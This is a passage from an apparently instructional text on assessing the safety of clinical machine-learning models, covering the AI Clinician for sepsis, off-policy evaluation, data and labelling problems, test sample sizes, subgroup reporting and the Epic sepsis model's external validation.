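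The team could not write a requirement for the best dose, but expert clinicians could describe doses that looked clearly wrong. They considered how the system might give too little or too much of each treatment and, with help from the literature, defined four unsafe scenarios. The rules for these scenarios use two pressures, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries. Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart and is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient has.

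| Unsafe decision | When the patient has | Data points with this condition | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and no more than 20 mL of fluid an hour | MAP below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg a minute) | MAP above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Highest fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

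Each rule traces back to a harm. For example, untreated low blood pressure can lead to organ failure and death, and very high blood pressure can cause bleeding and stroke.

Festor and colleagues first compared the original AI Clinician with the doctors in the records, using a range of blood pressure thresholds. The system made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations in every scenario except the one in which a patient with low MAP and low CVP receives no fluid. They then retrained the system with a reward that subtracted 30 points wherever a decision in the training data broke one of the rules.

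Across 984,269 data points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original system recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. (The doctors' counts in the table add up to more than their total, but one decision can break two rules.)

### How much the lower counts prove

The retrained system's score is weak evidence of safety, because the penalties and the safety test used the same four rules, and the reported totals come from the training data. The lower count shows that the penalties changed the system's behaviour as intended, but not that the system would avoid other dangerous doses or do as well with new patients. The original system's score is more independent in one respect, since its developers trained it before anyone wrote the rules.

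A better test would use hazards that the penalties did not cover and a separate set of patients. Festor and colleagues name some candidate hazards, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* project page mentions five unsafe scenarios, while the published paper has four, so a reviewer might also ask why the numbers differ.

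The retrained system also kept recommending unsafe doses at almost 2% of the data points. A penalty makes an action less attractive but does not forbid it. On the original reward scale, survival is worth 200 points more than death, so under a 30-point penalty one unsafe decision is as bad as a 15-percentage-point increase in the risk of death, if later rewards are weighted the same as earlier ones. That is a substantial clinical judgement, but the team chose the number by trial and error, looking for a penalty large enough to change the policy.

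The way the system groups patients may also explain some of the remaining unsafe recommendations. If a state includes patients with and without dangerously low blood pressure, a policy that gives one action per state treats them all alike. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reports that such mixed states bias the learned policy towards inaction, which is the error in two of the four scenarios.

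A developer could avoid this problem by allocating the requirement to ordinary software instead of the model. A few lines of code could compare each recommendation with the four rules and block any that broke them, so no unsafe recommendations would be displayed. Reviewers could check that code line by line. The developer would still have to decide what to show in place of a blocked dose.

Blocking would also make the rules' accuracy more important, and "unsafe" is only the experts' approximation of harm. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill in other ways, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and some people in the records were probably at the end of life. If many of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were correct,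 a system that makes fewer of them is not necessarily safer. The team did not examine whether patients did worse after these decisions.

### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Festor and colleagues also concluded that the penalties improved safety without harming performance. They estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained policy at 90 and the doctors' policy at 0. But they acknowledge that these estimates depend on the reward, and only the retrained policy lost points for every unsafe decision. The difference between 99.5 and 90 therefore cannot show whether survival fell or stayed the same.

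The figures are also hard to believe as predictions. If the reward kept its original scale, a value of 99.5 would mean that at least 99.7% of patients survived, and a value of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died. In the data for the original system, 22.5% of patients died.

Estimates like these come from off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate the value of another. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains the difficulties of this method, using sepsis as an example. Three of the paper's authors also helped develop the AI Clinician.

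A common technique is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have recommended. The weight for a patient with T decisions is:

weight = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_doc(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_doc(a_T|s_T)]

Here π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and π_doc(a|s) is the probability that the doctors choose it. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight × reward over all patients.

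Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose in each state, and doctors choose that dose half the time. If a patient's three doses all match the recommendations, that patient has a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and represents seven similar patients whose treatment differed, as well as themselves. A patient who received even one different dose has a weight of zero and doesn't count towards the estimate.

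Very few patients are left when stays are long. Stays in Gottesman and colleagues' data averaged 13 periods, and if each decision had an even chance of matching the policy, only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout. In their experiment, an average of just 25 of the 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate for the learned policy, and these patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 periods. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

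With so few patients, the basic estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Weighted versions of the technique gave more realistic numbers but introduced some bias. One weighted version ranked never giving either treatment above all other policies. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither treatment and were less ill to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested a simpler argument, based on plotting patients' death rates against the gap between the dose they received and the dose the system recommended. Deaths are usually lowest where the gap is zero, but this is weak evidence for the system, because the researchers found much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so large gaps go with more deaths even when the recommendations are worthless. Imperial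 College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported a similar pattern for the AI Clinician, with patients less likely to survive when their doctor's decision differed from the system's.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, raised similar objections to the AI Clinician itself. They noted that in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They argued that importance sampling largely excludes hard cases in which the system disagrees with the doctor, while the doctors' score includes every patient who died despite good care. They also objected to the four-hour periods. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers with a vasopressor within one period, the record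 may show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug, and the system could learn to copy this pattern.

Jeter and colleagues then built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the reconstruction was a different model, trained on a much smaller and narrower group, and that one patient proves little. That is a fair answer to the reconstruction. They also said that the no-drug policy's score reflects only the healthiest patients and so cannot be compared with the other policies' scores. They added that the AI Clinician does not share this bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

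The second part of that answer is less convincing. The AI Clinician's score also comes only from patients whose treatment matched its recommendations, and these patients can be unrepresentative even if they were all treated. Komorowski and colleagues noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. This keeps the system from recommending bizarre doses, but at that rate a patient's treatment would almost never match the recommendations for a whole stay. They also showed that their model of patients reproduced the actual death rate almost exactly, at 22.47% against 22.5%. But that simulation followed the doctors' policy, so it does not test predictions about a different one. In their reply, they conceded that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem" and said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

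The two groups also disagreed about rewards. Jeter and colleagues wanted a short-term reward for restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments can improve such measurements and still reduce survival, and that trials comparing blood pressure targets had found no difference in deaths. This objection also weakens the case for the later safety rules, because all four use blood pressure to identify danger.

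Newer evaluation methods have not removed the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tested several reinforcement-learning methods on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Importance sampling was useless, with an effective sample of about 94 patients. Another technique, which fits a separate model to predict a policy's value, suggested a small improvement over doctors.

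When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration to the reward, the estimated improvement rose from 0.0069 to 0.0101 and became highly significant. But sicker patients receive different treatment and have worse outcomes regardless, so the reward partly measured how ill patients were on arrival. After Rhee corrected for this, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The study has a single author, who works at a company, and it covers a different disease, but it gives a reviewer good reason to ask for the same correction when a developer adds safety penalties to a reward.

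### Towards the bedside

A prospective study, which follows patients from the time the system is in place, would avoid some of these problems. The summary of the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts, hiding its results from the doctors on duty, and then to show its recommendations to clinicians. According to Imperial College London's trial registration, *AI Clinician XP2*, XP1 presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors to check the system's safety with current British patients.

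The setting still matters. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a separate assessment of whether the AI Clinician could move from intensive care to emergency departments. It reports that fewer than 1% of emergency department patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. A developer who limited the claim to intensive care during scoping would have to reopen the argument before selling the system to an emergency department.

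XP2 would run the AI Clinician in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with an estimated 64 patients and doctors in total. In early 2026 its registration still listed the study as "not yet enrolling". The study would test whether real-time use is feasible, in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes.

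## What tests on recorded patients can and cannot show

A developer can test a model before anyone uses it at the bedside. Hospital records contain the scans, blood results and diagnoses of past patients, so the developer can run the model on them and count its errors without putting anyone at risk. This kind of test suits diagnostic models better than the AI Clinician, because the records usually show what disease the patient turned out to have. But mistakes in the records distort the error count, and the number of patients limits how low an error rate the developer can claim.

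### Four criteria for the data

In AMLAS, developers write requirements for the data as well as for the model. Paterson and colleagues use four criteria, which they drew from a survey of earlier research. The table applies them to the eye clinic, with invented requirements:

| Criterion | Meaning | Example of a requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble the operating environment. | All scans come from newly referred patients and from the clinic's make of scanner. | A comparison of ages, diagnoses and scanners with the clinic's recent records |
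| Completeness | The data cover the conditions in which the model has to work. | Every referral group includes blurred scans and patients with a second eye disease. | A count of patients for each combination |
| Accuracy | Errors in collecting, processing and labelling stay within stated limits. | Two graders label each scan, and a senior doctor settles disagreements. | Rates of agreement, and a second check of a random sample |
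| Balance | Each class has enough examples. | Each referral group has at least 1,000 training scans. | A count for each group, and separate results for the smallest |

Medical data often lack relevance because they were collected for another purpose. Challen and colleagues mention collections of "interesting cases" and a skin-cancer model trained on photographs of lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy. Such a model may do worse at screening the general population, whose lesions look different.

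Completeness becomes harder to achieve as the conditions multiply. Two makes of scanner, three levels of image quality, four referral groups and three age bands give 72 combinations, and the six road conditions in Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example give up to 1,728. The developers in that example have too few pictures taken in heavy rain, so they add artificial ones. A clinical developer could similarly blur sharp scans, but would need evidence that artificial blur affects the model as real blur does.

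Balance can conflict with relevance. Models learn best from roughly equal numbers of patients with and without a disease, so developers often add or remove cases to even out the groups. Challen and colleagues warn that the resulting model will over-diagnose the rare condition unless the developer corrects for the change. For example, suppose half the training patients have the disease, but only 5% of the clinic's patients do. If the model is well calibrated on its training data, a clinic patient given a 50% probability of disease has only a 5% chance of having it.

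### Leakage between training and test data

AMLAS divides the data into three sets. The team trains and adjusts the model on development data, and compares finished candidates on internal test data. The verification data stays unused until the team has chosen a model, and people outside the team should collect and manage it. This separation prevents leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model during development and makes it score better than it would on new patients.

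Patients who appear in both the training set and the test set are one source of leakage. The referral network at Moorfields was trained on about two scans per patient. If a team divided such a collection scan by scan, many patients would have scans in both sets, and the model could score well by recognising retinas from the training set. Dividing the collection by patient prevents this.

Leakage also occurs when one of the inputs already reflects the answer. For example, a model that predicts sepsis might use antibiotic orders as an input. In old records, these orders are a good sign of sepsis because doctors wrote them when they suspected it. The model would perform well in the test but be useless on the ward, because its alarm would come after the doctor had acted. Even a routine step, such as filling gaps in the training records with averages, can leak a little information if the averages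 include data from the test patients.

A developer can support a claim of no leakage with a comparison of patient identifiers across the data sets, a record of when each input became available, and a log of who opened the verification data and when. A high score cannot replace this evidence, because leakage also produces high scores.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Even a few wrong labels can badly distort the result when the disease is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and that 2% of the labels in each group are wrong. Then one diseased patient is labeled healthy, and 19 healthy patients are labeled diseased. A perfect model would raise the alarm for all 50 diseased patients and nobody else. But it would raise the alarm for only 49 of the 68 patients labeled diseased, so its sensitivity would appear to be 72%.

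Labelling errors can also make a model look better than it is, as with Moorfields patients whose disease never reached the hospital's notes. A similar problem arises when doctors do the definitive test mainly on patients who already look ill. Imagine 100 people have a cancer and a model detects 80. Doctors biopsy all 80, but only five of the 20 the model missed. The records will show 85 cancers, so the model's sensitivity will appear to be 94% instead of 80%. A developer can reduce this error by following up the patients who had no biopsy, or by doing the definitive test on a random sample of them.

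Some diagnoses, such as pneumonia, have no definitive test to settle disagreements between experts. A developer can ask several experts to label each patient independently and then discuss their disagreements, which makes the labels more stable but not necessarily correct. Dropping the disputed patients would be worse, because they are likely to be the hardest cases. At Moorfields, a test limited to patients on whom all eight experts agreed would leave out more than a third of the clinic's cases.

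### A label that measured the wrong thing

A label can be recorded accurately and still be a poor measure of what a model is meant to find. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The model was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute because insurance claims record it well and sicker people usually need more care.

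The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The model treated the groups alike when judged by cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score.

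The explanation is that Black patients received less care than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and their care cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including practical barriers to reaching care, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs, even though the model did not use race as an input.

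A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models that differed only in the label, and tested them on the third of the data they had held back. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, which is a disadvantage only if that is its purpose. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

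Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors considered enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who enrolled in the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%.

The four data criteria might not have exposed the problem, because cost data can be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the label would also have passed a conventional validity check. In AMLAS, the mistake belongs to the requirements stage, when a developer translates "find the patients with the greatest needs" into something a model can predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has reviewers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

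A developer can answer it by comparing the scores with measures of health that played no part in training, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Using several measures helps because each has its own faults. A count of chronic conditions, for instance, leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who struggle to see a doctor.

### How many patients a test needs

Suppose the data are sound and the model detects 90% of the diseased patients in the test. A different sample of patients would have given a slightly different figure. If the true sensitivity is p and the test includes n diseased patients, the 95% confidence interval extends about this far on either side of the estimate:

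d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for n gives the number of diseased patients the test needs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points, the developer needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 patients with the disease. If 5% of patients have the disease, the developer must test about 7,700 people to find that many. A developer who tested only 384 people in total could expect about 19 with the disease, and the estimate could easily be wrong by 13 points.

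Developers can save effort by collecting diseased and healthy patients separately, but the positive predictive value in such a test is meaningless because the developers chose the proportion of diseased patients. They also risk picking unusually clear cases.

A test of a model that predicts probabilities must also include enough patients to check its calibration. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, by Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), recommends at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, by Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), treats such rules of thumb as only a starting point, because the right number depends on the model and the setting.

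A simulation based on a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate illustrates the danger of small tests. It generated 100 studies of 100 patients each, assuming that the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate of deterioration still ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A reviewer who saw only one of these studies could have rejected a good model, and a bad model could pass a similar test by chance.

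Riley and colleagues' method starts from the expected outcome rate, the expected performance and the spread of the model's predictions. The developer decides how precise each performance measure has to be, calculates a sample size for each, and uses the largest. For the covid-19 model, where 43% of patients deteriorated, the AUC required 347 patients and the overall agreement between predicted and observed rates required 423. The calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious, required 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate, about twice the older ideal of 200. The test would need even more patients if the patients' predicted risks were closer together than in the original data.

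### The rule of three

Safety limits usually concern errors that should be rare, so a test may find none even if the true error rate is above zero. A short calculation shows how high that rate could be.

If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

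Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and the upper bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

The 1.2% figure for the Moorfields test is 3/252. By the same rule, 300 cases without an error support a limit of 1%, and 30,000 support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Only cases in which the dangerous error could occur count towards these totals. If 5% of a clinic's patients were urgent, the developer would need records of 600,000 patients to find 30,000 urgent ones. A claim of a very low error rate therefore usually needs support from other parts of the safety case, such as a second check by a clinician.

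The bound rises quickly if the test finds any errors:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a 2% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 237 | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 315 | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 388 | 775 |

The bound of 2.5% for two wrong labels at Moorfields, for example, is 6.3/254.

The 95% confidence level is a convention, and it means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of passing a model whose true error rate is exactly at the limit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses 99.99% in an example about software that recognises stop signs. To support a limit of 0.2% with 100,000 test images, the software must miss fewer than 149 signs, although 0.2% of the images would be 200. At that level of confidence, a test with no errors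 supports a limit of about 9.2/n, or 3.7% for the 252 urgent patients at Moorfields.

### What breaks the rule

The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 urgent scans, three from each of 100 patients. If the model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more information than 100 scans from different patients would, and supports a limit closer to 3% than to 1%.

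The developer must also finalize the model before the test. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If a team tried 20 such models on the same 300 cases, and the models' errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would make no errors is about 63%. The team could then report that model's result as if it had tested only that model.

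Another assumption is that the test cases represent the patients the model will meet. Kläs and colleagues show how to allow for use outside the intended setting. Nobody can test every unexpected input, so they assume the worst, which is that the model always fails on them. If q is the proportion of such inputs, and b is the upper bound from the test, the overall bound is:

b × (1 − q) + q

Suppose 1% of the eye clinic's scans came from an unsupported machine. If every one of those scans counted as a failure, the overall bound would be 1.2% × 0.99 + 1%, or about 2.2%, which is above the 2% limit. That assumption is very pessimistic, but the calculation shows that a clinic might gain more safety from software that rejects unsupported scans than from thousands of extra test patients. The estimate of q usually depends partly on expert judgement, so the result is less objective than it looks.

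Developers who follow AMLAS deliberately break the assumption that test cases are representative. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to include more than the usual share of realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. This is a good way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how often they will occur. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats finding faults and estimating reliability as two distinct kinds of testing. To estimate reliability, it weights the results by how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

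Suppose half the urgent scans in a test are blurred, compared with 5% in the clinic. The model makes the dangerous error on 4% of the blurred scans and 0.5% of the clear ones. Its error rate in the test is 2.25%, which is above the 2% limit, but its expected rate in the clinic is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%. The developer should report both figures. The lower one is the better estimate for the clinic as a whole, but patients with blurred scans still face a 4% risk, and the developer may need to send those scans to a specialist. Each group also needs enough cases for its own upper bound on the error rate, so the test must still be large even when the results are weighted.

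### Where to set the alarm

Sensitivity depends on the alarm threshold, which the developer should choose before the final test. Picking the threshold that gives the best result on that test is another form of leakage.

A lower threshold detects more diseased patients and raises more false alarms. Net benefit puts both on one scale. Let t be the risk at which a clinician would be just willing to act. In a test of N patients:

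net benefit = (true alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

If t is 10%, then t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true alarm. The table compares four policies for the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, of whom 50 have the disease. The third policy is the original model, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The fourth uses a lower alarm threshold, which raises the sensitivity to 96% and reduces the specificity to 76%.

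| Policy | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients when t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act on everybody | 50 | 950 | 50 − 950/9 = −55.6 |
| Original threshold | 45 | 95 | 45 − 95/9 = 34.4 |
| Lower threshold | 48 | 228 | 48 − 228/9 = 22.7 |

The original threshold is the best of the four. Its net benefit equals that of finding about 34 diseased patients with no false alarms. The lower threshold finds three more patients but adds 133 false alarms, or 44 for each extra patient, far more than the nine the clinician would accept. If t were 40%, the original threshold's net benefit would be 45 − 95 × 2/3, or −18.3, which is worse than acting on nobody.

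Riley and colleagues advise developers to choose t with clinical experts and patient groups, based on the treatment that would follow. If a model is well calibrated, the alarm threshold should equal t. Net benefit also assumes that clinicians treat every patient who triggers an alarm and no one else, but a test on old records cannot show whether they would.

### Results for subgroups

A good overall figure can conceal a poor one for some patients. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology*, calculate how poor it could be. Suppose a subgroup makes up a proportion x of the diseased patients, and the overall sensitivity is S. The subgroup's sensitivity is lowest if every missed patient belongs to it, which gives:

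minimum sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

An overall sensitivity figure guarantees little about the sensitivity for a subgroup. Across 27 studies of one product for reading chest X-rays, the average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up an average of 47% of patients. If women made up the same share of patients with disease, the sensitivity for women could have been as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. Under the same assumption, the sensitivity for a subgroup that made up 14% of patients could have been zero. These are mathematical limits, not evidence that the product performs badly for anyone.

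The remedy is to report each subgroup separately, which requires many more patients. If a test has 384 diseased patients and a subgroup makes up a tenth of them, the estimate of sensitivity for that subgroup is based on about 38 people. An estimate of 90% would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points. The problem is worse for rare and dangerous errors, because 30 cases without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 10%.

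Walston and colleagues applied a similar calculation to studies of products that detect tuberculosis. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points for each sex, a study needs at least 139 patients of each sex with the disease. If 10% of those tested have tuberculosis, the study must test about 2,800 people in total. By this standard, 14 of the 21 data sets may have been too small.

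Developers should name the subgroups before the test. With 20 subgroups, one is likely to look significantly different by chance, and a developer who can choose afterwards may report only the reassuring ones. The list should come from the hazard analysis, so it may include scanner types or second illnesses as well as sex, age and ethnicity. Subgroup results also depend on which label the predictions are checked against. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost, and it would have passed a comparison between Black and White patients if the testers had checked only those predictions.

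### "As good as clinicians" as a benchmark

Many developers compare their model with clinicians instead of with a fixed limit. Dong and colleagues suggest a principle from existing safety regulation, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as the system it replaces or as a human. This avoids holding software to a higher standard than people, but the developer has to define "as good as".

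Finding no statistically significant difference does not show that a model performs as well as clinicians, because a small test can miss a large difference. Suppose a model and a group of clinicians assess the same 100 diseased patients. The clinicians detect 90, including ten that the model misses, and the model detects 85, including five that the clinicians miss. The model's sensitivity is five percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher. The difference is not statistically significant, but the model could be much worse.

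A non-inferiority test deals with this by first setting a margin, the largest acceptable loss of performance. The developer can claim the model is "non-inferior" only if every value in the confidence interval is better than that loss. With a margin of five points, the model in the example fails. If a test of 1,000 diseased patients found equal sensitivities and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would extend about 2.4 points either way, and the model would pass.

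The margin is a safety judgement, so it needs a justification based on harm. In a clinic where 50 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, a five-point loss of sensitivity means 2.5 more missed patients per 1,000. That might be tolerable for a slow-growing condition and unacceptable for one that causes blindness within weeks. The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it could easily be chosen to fit them. Margins can also add up. If a hospital replaced the model with another that was non-inferior to it by the same margin, the new model could be almost ten points worse than the clinicians.

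The choice of measure can also make the comparison unfair. Dermatologists' caution about doubtful moles lowers their measured accuracy, so a less cautious model could score higher on accuracy and still miss more cancers. A fairer comparison would set separate margins for missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies. It would also check which cancers the model missed, because a model that makes as many errors as clinicians may make them on more dangerous cases.

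### Reporting guidelines and current practice

A reviewer can assess these matters only if the developer reports them. The medical statistician Gary Collins said in a 2025 lecture, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence*, that a published report is often the only tangible evidence that a study took place.

Two reporting guidelines cover most retrospective tests. TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or test prediction models. It extends the earlier TRIPOD guideline, under which, as Riley and colleagues note, authors should explain how they arrived at their sample size. STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to the 2015 version, following a consensus process with more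 than 240 participants. Sounderajah and colleagues encourage authors to describe their data sets, the AI test and how they evaluated it, and any concerns about bias and fairness.

Following a reporting guideline makes a study easier to judge but does not make it a good one. A developer could comply fully while reporting a test on 40 badly labelled patients. PROBAST+AI, a separate tool, helps reviewers judge the risk of bias in a study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a set of recommendations for a new cancer test, advises using this kind of appraisal alongside the reporting guidelines.

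Published studies often leave out information that a safety case would need. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. They found that 392 of the studies gave the number of patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 gave both the numbers and the product's performance for at least one such grouping, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. They found no evidence that newer studies were more likely to report subgroup performance. Their search ended in November 2024, before the STARD-AI guideline appeared, so the review cannot show whether the guideline has improved reporting.

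Some authorised devices have no public clinical test. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by August 2024. It found a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the public documents did not contain this information.

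Manufacturers later recalled 2.6% of the devices with a study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. The difference is suggestive, but there were only 43 recalls, and 29 of them involved products that combined software with hardware. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Recalls are also a poor measure of a model's accuracy, because a hospital may never discover that a model is missing patients it should flag.

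## Performance at other hospitals, on altered inputs and under attack

The error rates a developer measures in a test apply only to patients like those in the test. Data from another hospital, or from the same hospital a few years later, can differ from the data used to develop the model. This is called distribution shift. The main way to find out whether it affects the model's performance is external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a place or period not used in its development.

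### Why a good result may not transfer

Hospitals differ most obviously in their patients. A model that easily separates people with sepsis from people with sprained ankles may perform worse in a cancer hospital, where many patients without sepsis also have a fever and abnormal blood results. Hospitals also use different equipment, and the Moorfields model failed on a second make of scanner.

Differences in treatment and record-keeping are harder to see. Suppose one hospital measures lactate, a blood chemical that often rises in sepsis, in every emergency patient, while another measures it only when a doctor suspects sepsis. A model trained at the second hospital could learn to treat any lactate result, even a normal one, as a warning sign, and would then raise false alarms at the first. Billing codes cause a similar problem because hospitals code the same illness differently, so a model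 trained on one hospital's codes partly learns that hospital's coding habits.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis. The model adds up weighted items from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

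The best-known outside test appeared in 2021. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others applied the model to past patients at the university's own hospital. They defined sepsis by criteria close to those of the federal health agencies, and counted only scores from before its onset. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert at a score of six or more, the results for 38,455 hospital stays were:

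| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Most of the correct alerts were of little use, because doctors had given antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients it correctly flagged. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

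Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to the teams having labelled sepsis differently, and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But a hospital buys such a model to find sepsis that its doctors have not yet noticed, and Epic's AUC was not evidence that the model could do this.

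According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also pointed out that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might have missed.

The objection about the threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. The argument about tuning is better, but it implies that a hospital cannot rely on the developer's figures until it has tested the model itself.

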